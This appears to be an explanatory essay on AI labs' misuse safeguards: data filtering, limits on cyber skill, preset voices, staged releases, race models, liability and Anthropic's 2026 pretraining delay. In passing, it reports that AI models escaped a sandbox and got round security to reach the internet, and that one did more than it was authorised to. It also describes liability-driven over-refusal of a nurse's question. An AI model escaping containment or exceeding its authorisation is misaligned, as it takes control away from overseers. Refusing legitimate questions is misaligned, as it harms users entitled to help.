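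They also tried adding false documents about the subject, hoping the model would learn wrong answers. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. With molecules, by contrast, Campbell and colleagues had found that wrong data worked better than missing data. It is harder to invent a consistent false account of a whole science than a wrong number for one molecule.

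Anthropic's experiment had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. On a test of hazardous knowledge, a medium-sized model trained on the remaining data got 30.8% right, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on everything. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the part above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

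(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

If a model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, these scores mean that it knew about 12% of the answers without the filter and 8% with it. Neither model would have helped a terrorist much. Tests of prose, code, mathematics and ordinary science showed no significant loss, so the filter was well targeted, but it removed only about a third of the few answers the model knew.

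Choosing which documents to remove was harder than it had seemed. Chen and colleagues found that the classifier that did best on specially written test documents made results slightly worse when they added it as a second check on real ones. They suspect the real documents were too different from the invented ones. O'Brien and colleagues had preferred to err towards removing too much, which may explain part of the gap between the two teams' results, but the models and tests also differed.

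All these models are far smaller than the ones that labs sell, but *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that filtering works better as models get larger. The experiment removed medical tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, instead of whole documents. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered text would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to predict medical text as well as one trained on all the text, and the factor was lower for smaller models. Customers would probably not buy a general assistant that lacked medical knowledge, though, so a lab also has to find a subject that is dangerous and that few of them would miss.

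A lab would lose less by removing a hazardous subject from a model if it could restore that subject for some customers. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a way to do this called GRAM, which the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM gives the model a separate module for each hazardous subject. Training on text about viruses, for example, changes only the virus module. After training, the company can delete or keep each module, so one training run with four modules produces 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

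Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, at every model size tested up to 5 billion parameters, and did not make the model worse at other things. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed tasks. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will. The company also warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them.

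### Training one skill down

Cybersecurity is probably one of those abilities. On 16 April 2026, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to the public. Anthropic said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it had tried to improve the model's programming without making it better at hacking.

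The attempt to limit Opus 4.7's hacking ability seemed at first to have succeeded. According to The Decoder, the model scored 64.3% on a demanding programming test, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6. On a test of reproducing known security flaws from a short description, it scored 73%, down from 74%. But in its announcement, Anthropic did not explain the method or give results for a version trained without it. Hacking ability might have risen slowly in this version even without the method.

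The gap did not last. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests and safeguards, put the new model at 78.8% on the same test. Another test gave each model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working exploits, with 250 attempts in all. The results without safeguards, taken from that document and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, were:

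| Model | Who could use it, and from when in 2026 | Full exploits in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | the public, 16 April | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | the public, 28 May | 22 |
| Opus 5 | the public, 24 July | 131 |
| Mythos Preview | selected organisations, 7 April | 177 |
| Mythos 5 | approved customers, 9 June | 221 |

Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and attributes the model's skill at them to general improvements. The UK's AI Security Institute found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as the two Mythos models on its simulated networks. In one simulation of a company's network, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in eight of ten attempts. By September, the public model equalled or beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

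So whatever Anthropic did to Opus 4.7, the public models had made up the difference within about five months. A lab that wants to limit this skill has to work against its own progress in programming with every new model.

Filters had a much larger effect on the same models. With safeguards switched on, Opus 4.7's score for reproducing flaws fell from 73.1% to 7.1%, Opus 4.8's fell from 78.8% to 1.0%, and neither model made any progress on the Firefox exploits. The tests did not measure how well the filters resist attempts to get around them. Filters also block defenders, but a company can loosen them in an afternoon. For Opus 5, Anthropic let everybody look for flaws in source code, which programmers mostly have for their own software, but kept blocking searches for flaws in finished programs, which are more often an attacker's job. Retraining could hardly make this distinction, because both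 tasks require nearly the same skill.

### GPT-2

A developer can also build a model and withhold the full version. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full model to write convincing fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August, checking for signs of misuse between releases. It released the full model in November.

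Researchers and developers therefore had to wait nine months for the best version. The limit worked for only six months, because in August two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

OpenAI's report on the final release of GPT-2 describes a study in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model, with twice as many parameters as the 774-million version, 6.91. Most of the improvement was already public by August, which suggests that withholding the full model after that did very little to reduce the danger.

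OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is more likely to be because GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing than because the delay had worked. It often drifted off topic after a few paragraphs, and people could be hired cheaply to write propaganda.

### Cloned and preset voices

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) introduced Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. The company let a few partners try it but did not release it widely, citing the risk of misuse in an election year. The partners had to get the speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how it was used.

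A general refusal would block beneficial uses, as one of the partners showed. Doctors at a hospital group in Rhode Island used Voice Engine to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. They had only the audio from a video she had made for a school project. A company that used Voice Engine to translate videos could also keep each speaker's own voice.

OpenAI had been using Voice Engine since September 2023 to let ChatGPT talk, but only in the voices of professional actors. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), developers could choose from six such voices, and GPT-4o, which produces speech directly, would also have preset voices.

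Restricting users to preset voices separates use from misuse unusually well. A fraudster posing as a grandson has to sound like him, while someone who wants a recipe read aloud doesn't care whose voice it is. The speech stays as natural as before, so most customers lose nothing. The main losers are people like the patient in Rhode Island, whom OpenAI could still serve through selected partners. But preset voices don't stop a caller who claims to be from the bank, because the victim doesn't know what the bank's staff sound like.

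The limit to preset voices has mostly held, though GPT-4o could still imitate other voices. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that in rare cases during testing, the model had suddenly started imitating the user's voice. The company added a second program that stops the output if it strays from the preset voice. A preset voice can also sound too much like someone else's. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew one called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, although OpenAI said it belonged to another actress.

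Voice Engine was still not on general sale a year after the preview. OpenAI has since offered custom voices to selected business customers, who have to submit a recording of the speaker giving consent. In 2024 it had said a wider release would need a similar requirement, along with a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy.

Microsoft was stricter with VALL-E 2, a research model that could imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. In July 2024 it said it had no plans to put the model into a product or give the public access, because people might use it to impersonate others or fool voice identification. It does not seem to have released the model publicly since. But in August 2025 Microsoft published a different speech model, VibeVoice, that could also imitate voices and that anyone could download. Microsoft took the VibeVoice code down within weeks, after finding that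 people were using it in ways the company had not intended, but others already had copies.

Withholding these models left voice cloning easy to get. ElevenLabs already sold a cloning product to anyone, and the magician who imitated President Biden had used it before OpenAI announced Voice Engine. Withholding Voice Engine probably stopped few frauds, although adding cloning to ChatGPT would have put it in front of far more people.

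ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, had to quickly suspend a little-noticed voice-cloning feature in its new video generator, Seedance 2.0. In February 2026 the news site TechNode reported that Pan Tianhong, a well-known technology reviewer, had given the generator a photograph of his face but no recording, and it had produced a voice almost identical to his. A face does not determine a voice, so the model had probably learned to connect the two from his many published videos.

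The suspension barely affected honest users. Anyone who wants to appear in a video with their own voice can record a few sentences, which also helps show that they consent. Guessing a voice from a photograph is mainly useful to someone who can't ask the person for a recording. The case also shows that a developer can't always set limits in advance, because it may not know what a model has learned until a customer discovers it.

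### Whether "too dangerous to release" is publicity

Many researchers mocked OpenAI in 2019 for announcing GPT-2 and then declaring it too dangerous to share, which won the model far more attention than a normal release would have. The same complaint arose over Voice Engine, OpenAI's voice cloning tool. Biometric Update's *OpenAI says its voice cloning tool is too effective for public release* remarked that the company "has rung this particular bell before", with its face recognition software and with Sora. OpenAI lent some support to the criticism by writing that it hoped the preview of Voice Engine "underscores its potential".

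News organisations also describe models as too dangerous to release. OECD's *Microsoft's VALL-E 2 AI Voice Cloning Raises Security Concerns*, a page that collects press reports, lists more than a dozen headlines from July 2024, many of which call the model too dangerous or too realistic to release. Microsoft used less dramatic language, describing VALL-E 2 as a research project that it did not plan to sell and mentioning the risks in a short ethics statement.

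One way to test the charge that companies set these limits for publicity is to look at what they gave up. Microsoft gave up little that anyone can measure, and in 2019 OpenAI had no product to sell. With Voice Engine, however, OpenAI left a growing market to others, so publicity seems an unlikely motive. Investors valued ElevenLabs at $1.1 billion in January 2024 and at $3.3 billion a year later, largely because it sold the kind of voice that OpenAI would not.

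Anthropic's launch of Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company published a chart in which Opus 4.7 performed worse than Mythos, a model most customers could not use. Although the chart made Opus look weaker, it was very good publicity for Mythos.

A sincere warning can also be wrong, as OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 probably was. Outsiders could judge such warnings better if a company said at the start what misuse it expected and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. OpenAI came closest to this with Voice Engine, when it said a wide release would require checks on the speaker's consent and a list of protected voices. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to set conditions that people could later hold it to.

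### Why realism and persuasion are hardest to limit

Limits inconvenienced honest users least when they removed something few of those users wanted, such as the genomes of certain viruses, a stranger's voice or a search engine for strangers' faces. In each case the developer could define the dangerous part separately from the rest of the product, so the limit affected little else. Limits worked badly when the danger depended on how good the model was at a general skill. Anthropic could not keep its models' hacking ability low for long while improving their programming, and Stability AI could not remove nudity as strictly as it did without making its model worse at drawing people.

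Realism has no dangerous part that a lab could remove. A model learns how light falls and how skin looks from all the photographs in its training data, including those of kitchens and mountains. Even if a lab removed all the news pictures, the model would still learn to make a convincing picture of a riot from pictures of crowds, streets and fires. Making the output look artificial would spoil it for every customer, so developers instead limit which people a model can depict and whose voices it can imitate. These limits protect people with a recognisable face or voice, but they don't prevent deception that doesn't depend on a real person's identity, such as a fake flood or an invented bank clerk.

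Persuasion is even harder to limit, because there is often no identity to protect either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relation is causal, limiting a model to 10 claims per conversation instead of 25 would make it about 4.5 points less persuasive. It would also make the model a worse tutor and doctor's assistant, since both explain things by giving facts. Filtering the training data would have the same problem, because a model learns argument from textbooks, court judgments and newspaper columns as well as from propaganda.

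Labs can forbid lies and flattery, but a propagandist with a true but one-sided case would still get nearly all of the model's help. Removing that help would also deny it to a doctor talking to a frightened patient.

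## How competition, open models and law change the choice

Some of the people a lab's filter blocks, such as propagandists and thieves, will find a different model. The misuse-use test did not account for this, because it counted all the harm the filter stops on the lab's own service as harm prevented.

### When misusers go elsewhere

The filter in the earlier example prevented 360 units of harm and cost legitimate users 20, for a score of 18. Suppose that 70% of the blocked misusers switch to a rival's model that is just as capable and doesn't block them. The filter then prevents only

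360 × (1 − 0.7) = 108 units

and its score falls to 108/20, or 5.4. It is still worth having, and would remain so until more than 94% of the misusers switched.

A blunt limit fails the test after much less misuse moves to rivals. When misuse did 5,000 units of harm, halving the capability for everybody passed because it prevented 2,500 units of harm and gave up 500 units of benefit. If 70% of the misuse it blocks moves to a rival, the limit prevents only 750 units of harm and barely passes. If 85% moves, it prevents 375 and fails.

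Legitimate users can switch too. If the rival serves 70% of those the filter blocks by mistake, legitimate users lose only 6 units in total, and the score returns to 18. The lab still loses those customers, and some will move the rest of their business to the rival. Competition therefore reduces the harm that a mistaken refusal does to the public but increases the lab's losses.

Rivals are seldom exactly equal. If people who switch can do only half as much harm with the other model, the filter prevents 234 units of harm instead of 108. A lab that is clearly ahead therefore prevents more harm with its safeguards than a lab whose rivals are its equals.

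### Racing to the precipice

Substitution assumes that rivals' behaviour is fixed, but a lab may also cut its own precautions because it fears losing to them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known mathematical model of this. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team a level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each then chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

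skill − caution

The winner's AI is safe with probability s, so the chance of disaster is 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team dislikes a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's skill, including their own, n teams all settle on the same caution:

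s = μ/(n × e), or 1 if that is smaller

More teams make the race more dangerous. Being slightly less cautious raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from making its own victory dangerous. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than recklessness in deciding who wins.

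Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill. The leader can afford caution equal to its lead divided by e, since with any more the second team would gain by taking a risk and overtaking it. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for caution. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
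|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increases the danger. Whether teams are safer knowing only their own skill or also each other's depends on the parameters. With μ at 1 and e at 0.5, two teams face a 56% risk if each knows only its own skill, and a 42% risk if they also know each other's. Both risks are higher than if neither team knew any skill levels, including its own.

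Some of these assumptions fit the AI market well. The leading labs are close together, and they learn a good deal about one another's progress from launches and published test scores. But no lab wins once and for all. Several sell similar models at once, and one that falls behind can regain the lead within months. Another assumption is that a disaster ruins the winner along with everybody else, whereas fraud and fake nudes mostly hurt people outside the lab. That assumption is too optimistic for misuse, because a lab has even less selfish reason to prevent misuse than to prevent a catastrophe.

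A later model, in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020), fits a product market better because teams earn money from products during the race as well as a prize at the end. Careless teams move faster, but they risk a setback, and if others catch them cutting corners, they earn nothing for that round.

Whether carelessness is worthwhile depends on how long the race lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can sell 10 units of product a month, or 9 if it takes precautions. A careless team gets caught in three months out of ten, so it averages 7, which is 2 fewer a month than a careful team. If carelessness helps it win a prize worth 100 units after ten months, the prize far exceeds the 20 units it loses. If the race lasts 100 months, it loses 200 units, which is more than the prize is worth.

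Han and colleagues conclude that a short race favours teams that ignore safety. They also find that strict rules don't always help, and that in some long races society would gain from more risk-taking. The race looks long to a lab selling a chatbot, for which monthly income matters, but short to a lab that expects AI to start building better AI within a year or two. The same company can hold both views, which may be why labs are sometimes careful with products and in a hurry with research.

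### Clauses for when a rival goes first

The labs' frameworks include provisions for a careless rival. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm the release and judge that reducing them "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

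A footnote in Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. If a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did, it promised to acknowledge the total risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government for regulation, but it did not promise to stay safer than the competitor.

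Google's 2025 framework was the vaguest of the three. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry because their value to society is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It also said that Google's adoption of them might depend on what others did, but Google did not promise to announce its decision.

OpenAI's version is the strictest, but its promise to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's requires little if the rival has none. The requirement to announce the change probably restrains the company more, because few executives would want to explain it.

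No lab appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. That is weak evidence that competition doesn't affect safeguards, because a company can respond to competitors in other ways. Google's staff can take into account what comparable public models already allow when they estimate a new model's risk, so they wouldn't need to invoke a clause. A company can also rewrite its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

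### Image rules and voice cloning

The history of image generators gives some support to the idea that competition leads labs to loosen their rules. When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it did not let users edit uploaded photographs of faces. On 22 August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which anyone could run at home without that restriction. Four weeks later OpenAI began letting users edit faces, and by the end of September it had dropped its waiting list.

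OpenAI's explanation was that its filters had improved and that users had good reasons to edit faces. Both may be true, but the company could also see that its rule did less to prevent fakes than it had in July and still annoyed customers who wanted to retouch portraits.

In March 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator and dropped its general ban on pictures of public figures. Grok had been making pictures of politicians since August 2024. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the change as a move from blanket refusals to rules aimed at preventing real harm, and said that public figures could opt out. The timing is consistent with competitive pressure, but OpenAI may also have come to think its old rule was too blunt.

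Most of xAI's competitors kept their limits on editing photographs of real people even while Grok's downloads were rising, so rivals did not always copy the loosest rule. The limits lost them little business, since few honest customers wanted the function, and they could see the trouble xAI was in.

Voice cloning is a clearer case of substitution. While OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, other companies sold the same ability with few checks. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs', had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent and mostly relied on the user to tick a box. A scammer whom OpenAI refused could find another supplier within minutes, so the share who switched was probably far above 70%. The partners who went without a wider release could also switch, which limits their loss.

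OpenAI did not respond to these sellers by putting Voice Engine on open sale. Race models don't explain this well, but OpenAI's commercial interests do, because cloned voices were a small part of what it could sell and one notorious fraud could have hurt sales of its other products.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Someone who switches to another company's service to misuse a model still faces that company's filters and staff. Switching to an open-weight model avoids both, so how much a lab's safeguards can achieve depends heavily on how long open models take to catch up.

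In late 2026, open-weight models were probably not far behind the leading closed models. Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). His figure covers closed Chinese models as well as open ones, so it is only a rough guide to the open-weight lag.

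Suppose that the filter in the example prevents 360 units of harm a month while no open model is as good, and 108 a month afterwards. It costs legitimate users 20 a month throughout. Over a year, two possible lags give these scores:

six-month lag: (6 × 360 + 6 × 108) / (12 × 20) = 11.7

three-month lag: (3 × 360 + 9 × 108) / (12 × 20) = 8.6

The filter is clearly worthwhile even with the shorter lag. A short lag weakens the case much more for measures that hurt every user, because their benefits only slightly outweighed their harms to begin with.

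Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the lag is most valuable as time to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls it an "adaptation buffer". The leading models can already do what criminals will soon be able to do with AI, so the world knows what to expect and can strengthen its defences beforehand.

Toner argues that building the best model gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wants to watch the most advanced developers can monitor a few enormous computing centres, but to stop anyone from having a model that can hack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year, until the authorities have to inspect anyone with a large garden.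 She thinks trying to prevent the spread forever would be both oppressive and ineffective.

She is equally critical of supporters of open models who stop there, because the danger remains. For cybersecurity, she suggests helping operators of power and water systems change their practices, building the newest models' skills into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, improving outbreak detection, and stockpiling protective equipment. She describes these suggestions as a sketch by a non-expert.

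Toner also wants to lengthen the buffer, and supports keeping the most advanced models private for months or years before equivalent open ones appear. Testing models early for dangerous abilities lengthens the buffer too, because people can start preparing sooner.

The plan's weakness is that preparations may take longer than the lag. A water company may need years to replace old equipment, and several months would hardly be enough time to buy the replacements. Toner admits that the lag could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves.

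Her approach suits software flaws better than realistic fakes. Developers can patch a program before criminals get a model that finds its flaws, but no patch can help voters spot a realistic fake. Banks can still stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity, and families can agree on a password for emergency calls, but there is hardly any comparable way to prepare for a fake nude.

### Customers and investors

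Restraint can also help a lab win customers. A company that connects an agent to its accounts wants to know that the agent won't do more than it was authorised to do, and many firms would rather not buy from a supplier known for sexual deepfakes. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over such behaviour, it protected customers as well as the public.

Buyers mostly reward safety that protects them. An advertising agency loses nothing if someone else uses the same image model to humiliate a schoolteacher. Security firms complained about Anthropic's filters because the filters' mistakes hurt them, while blocking attacks protected someone else. Customers therefore give labs a good reason to make agents obedient and a weaker one to prevent misuse.

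*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei on another route, through recruitment. Amodei says that when new employees chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. According to him, those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice, and customers or the press sometimes have the same effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care to fit in. Even so, recruitment pressure helps explain why labs copy some precautions that bring in no revenue.

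### Courts and regulators

Courts can make a lab pay for harm to people who aren't its customers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Florida had sued the company in June over harm to ChatGPT's users, and eight other states did the same in October.

Liability matters more than the size of any single fine suggests, because it gives a lab reason to keep a filter even when most misusers can switch to a rival. In the earlier example, the lab bore 1% of the harm and received 20% of the value, so the filter saved it 3.6 units of harm but lost it 4 units of value. If courts made the lab bear 2% of the harm, the filter would save it 7.2 units, more than the 4 it would lose. It would save the full 7.2 even if 70% of the misusers switched to a rival, because courts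 would hold the rival responsible for what they did there.

The same incentive can make a lab too cautious. It may refuse a nurse's question about overdoses because a refusal seldom leads to a lawsuit. Liability also works slowly, and victims have to show who caused the harm, which is hard when a fake has passed through several websites.

Amodei wants regulation as well as liability. In another passage quoted by Mowshowitz, he argues that lawsuits alone cannot ensure safety, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. A small company may also be unable to pay for the damage it causes, so the threat of a large judgment deters it less.

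Regulators have moved fastest on sexual images. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X over the images Grok was producing. Under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The Act was written mainly for social networks and search engines and does not cover every chatbot, so Ofcom could act more easily on Grok's replies on X than on the private app.

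Since December 2026, an amendment to the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is larger.

Under a ban of this kind, a lab that blocks "undressing" no longer loses customers to rivals that obey the law, because they must block it too. If the ban cut the share of blocked misusers who switch to another tool from 70% to 20%, the filter in the example would prevent 288 units of harm instead of 108. The ban can do little about someone who already has an open-weight model on a home computer, but it can remove public services that are easy to use, and most of the harm from Grok came from how easy it was to use.

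Such laws work best when the banned function is easy to define and honest users have little need for it. A similar ban on persuasive chatbots would hurt doctors, and a ban on software that finds security flaws would hurt the people who defend computer systems. For those abilities, governments have focused on who gets access and what tests come first.

### Anthropic's delay and release pause

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused much of its largest training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

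In September, Amodei (2026) took up the employees' theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that labs had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He had long hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

Anthropic's chief executive called for an AI slowdown, and his rivals Altman and Musk quickly agreed in principle (CNA's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026)). Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). He also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to let in outside evaluators. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs train on, gave the opposite advice: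 "Run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)).

Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so without a waiver each AI company had to decide alone whether to slow down. Amodei wanted the US government to waive those rules so that companies could slow down together, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

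On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was meant to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that the delay could be extended in January if progress was too slow. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to safety work.

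The release pause was a separate decision and had more to do with misuse. Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, though models already on sale stayed available. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

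The pause shows how a product's launch date can depend on a safeguard. Anthropic kept the new models' programming and persuasion abilities intact but delayed sales until it could screen customers' requests, as it had with Mythos Preview in the spring. Google's 13-day restriction of Gemini 4 Argon followed much the same logic.

As a third, experimental measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, to slow the process in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.

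### What the delay cost and what it bought

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Anthropic was giving up part of its lead to be more cautious. ABC News also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, so it made more progress in six weeks than it used to.

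The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so staff can keep improving their methods and use what they learn in the run that starts in January.

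The waiting period has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to its 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support it. In both analyses, the wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

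If the estimate of two to three days is about right, Anthropic also gave up less of its technical lead than "six weeks" suggests. It may still lose six weeks of sales from the new model, and the release pause costs it money sooner. The estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives, not what Anthropic's staff achieve in the meantime. Stopping thieves from copying a model could be worth far more than a three-day delay, since a stolen model has none of the company's filters.

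Some readers doubted the delay was real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for post-training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News. One day's trading doesn't show that investors liked the delay, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any restraint makes a company's share price fall.

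OpenAI responded within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The two also proposed shared safety standards and defended competition, arguing that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security measures to reach the internet, and both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

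Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind Anthropic's example. Anthropic believes it must stay near the front to set the standard for others, but doing so pushes everyone else to go faster. He points out that a company can also set an example from second place. The defence of staying near the front is that a company that stops alone could leave the field to someone worse. A commenter on the post about the delay gave an illustration in which AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if a careful company leads and 60% if another does, so the careful company should not drop out. But the company has to guess both probabilities, one for itself and one for its rivals, and almost every lab believes it is the careful one.

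Lifland objects that no domestic slowdown can be long enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. They disagree less about misuse, because a few months can be enough to improve a filter or fix a known flaw. A lab can gain that much time by itself, provided nobody releases an equally capable model without safeguards first.
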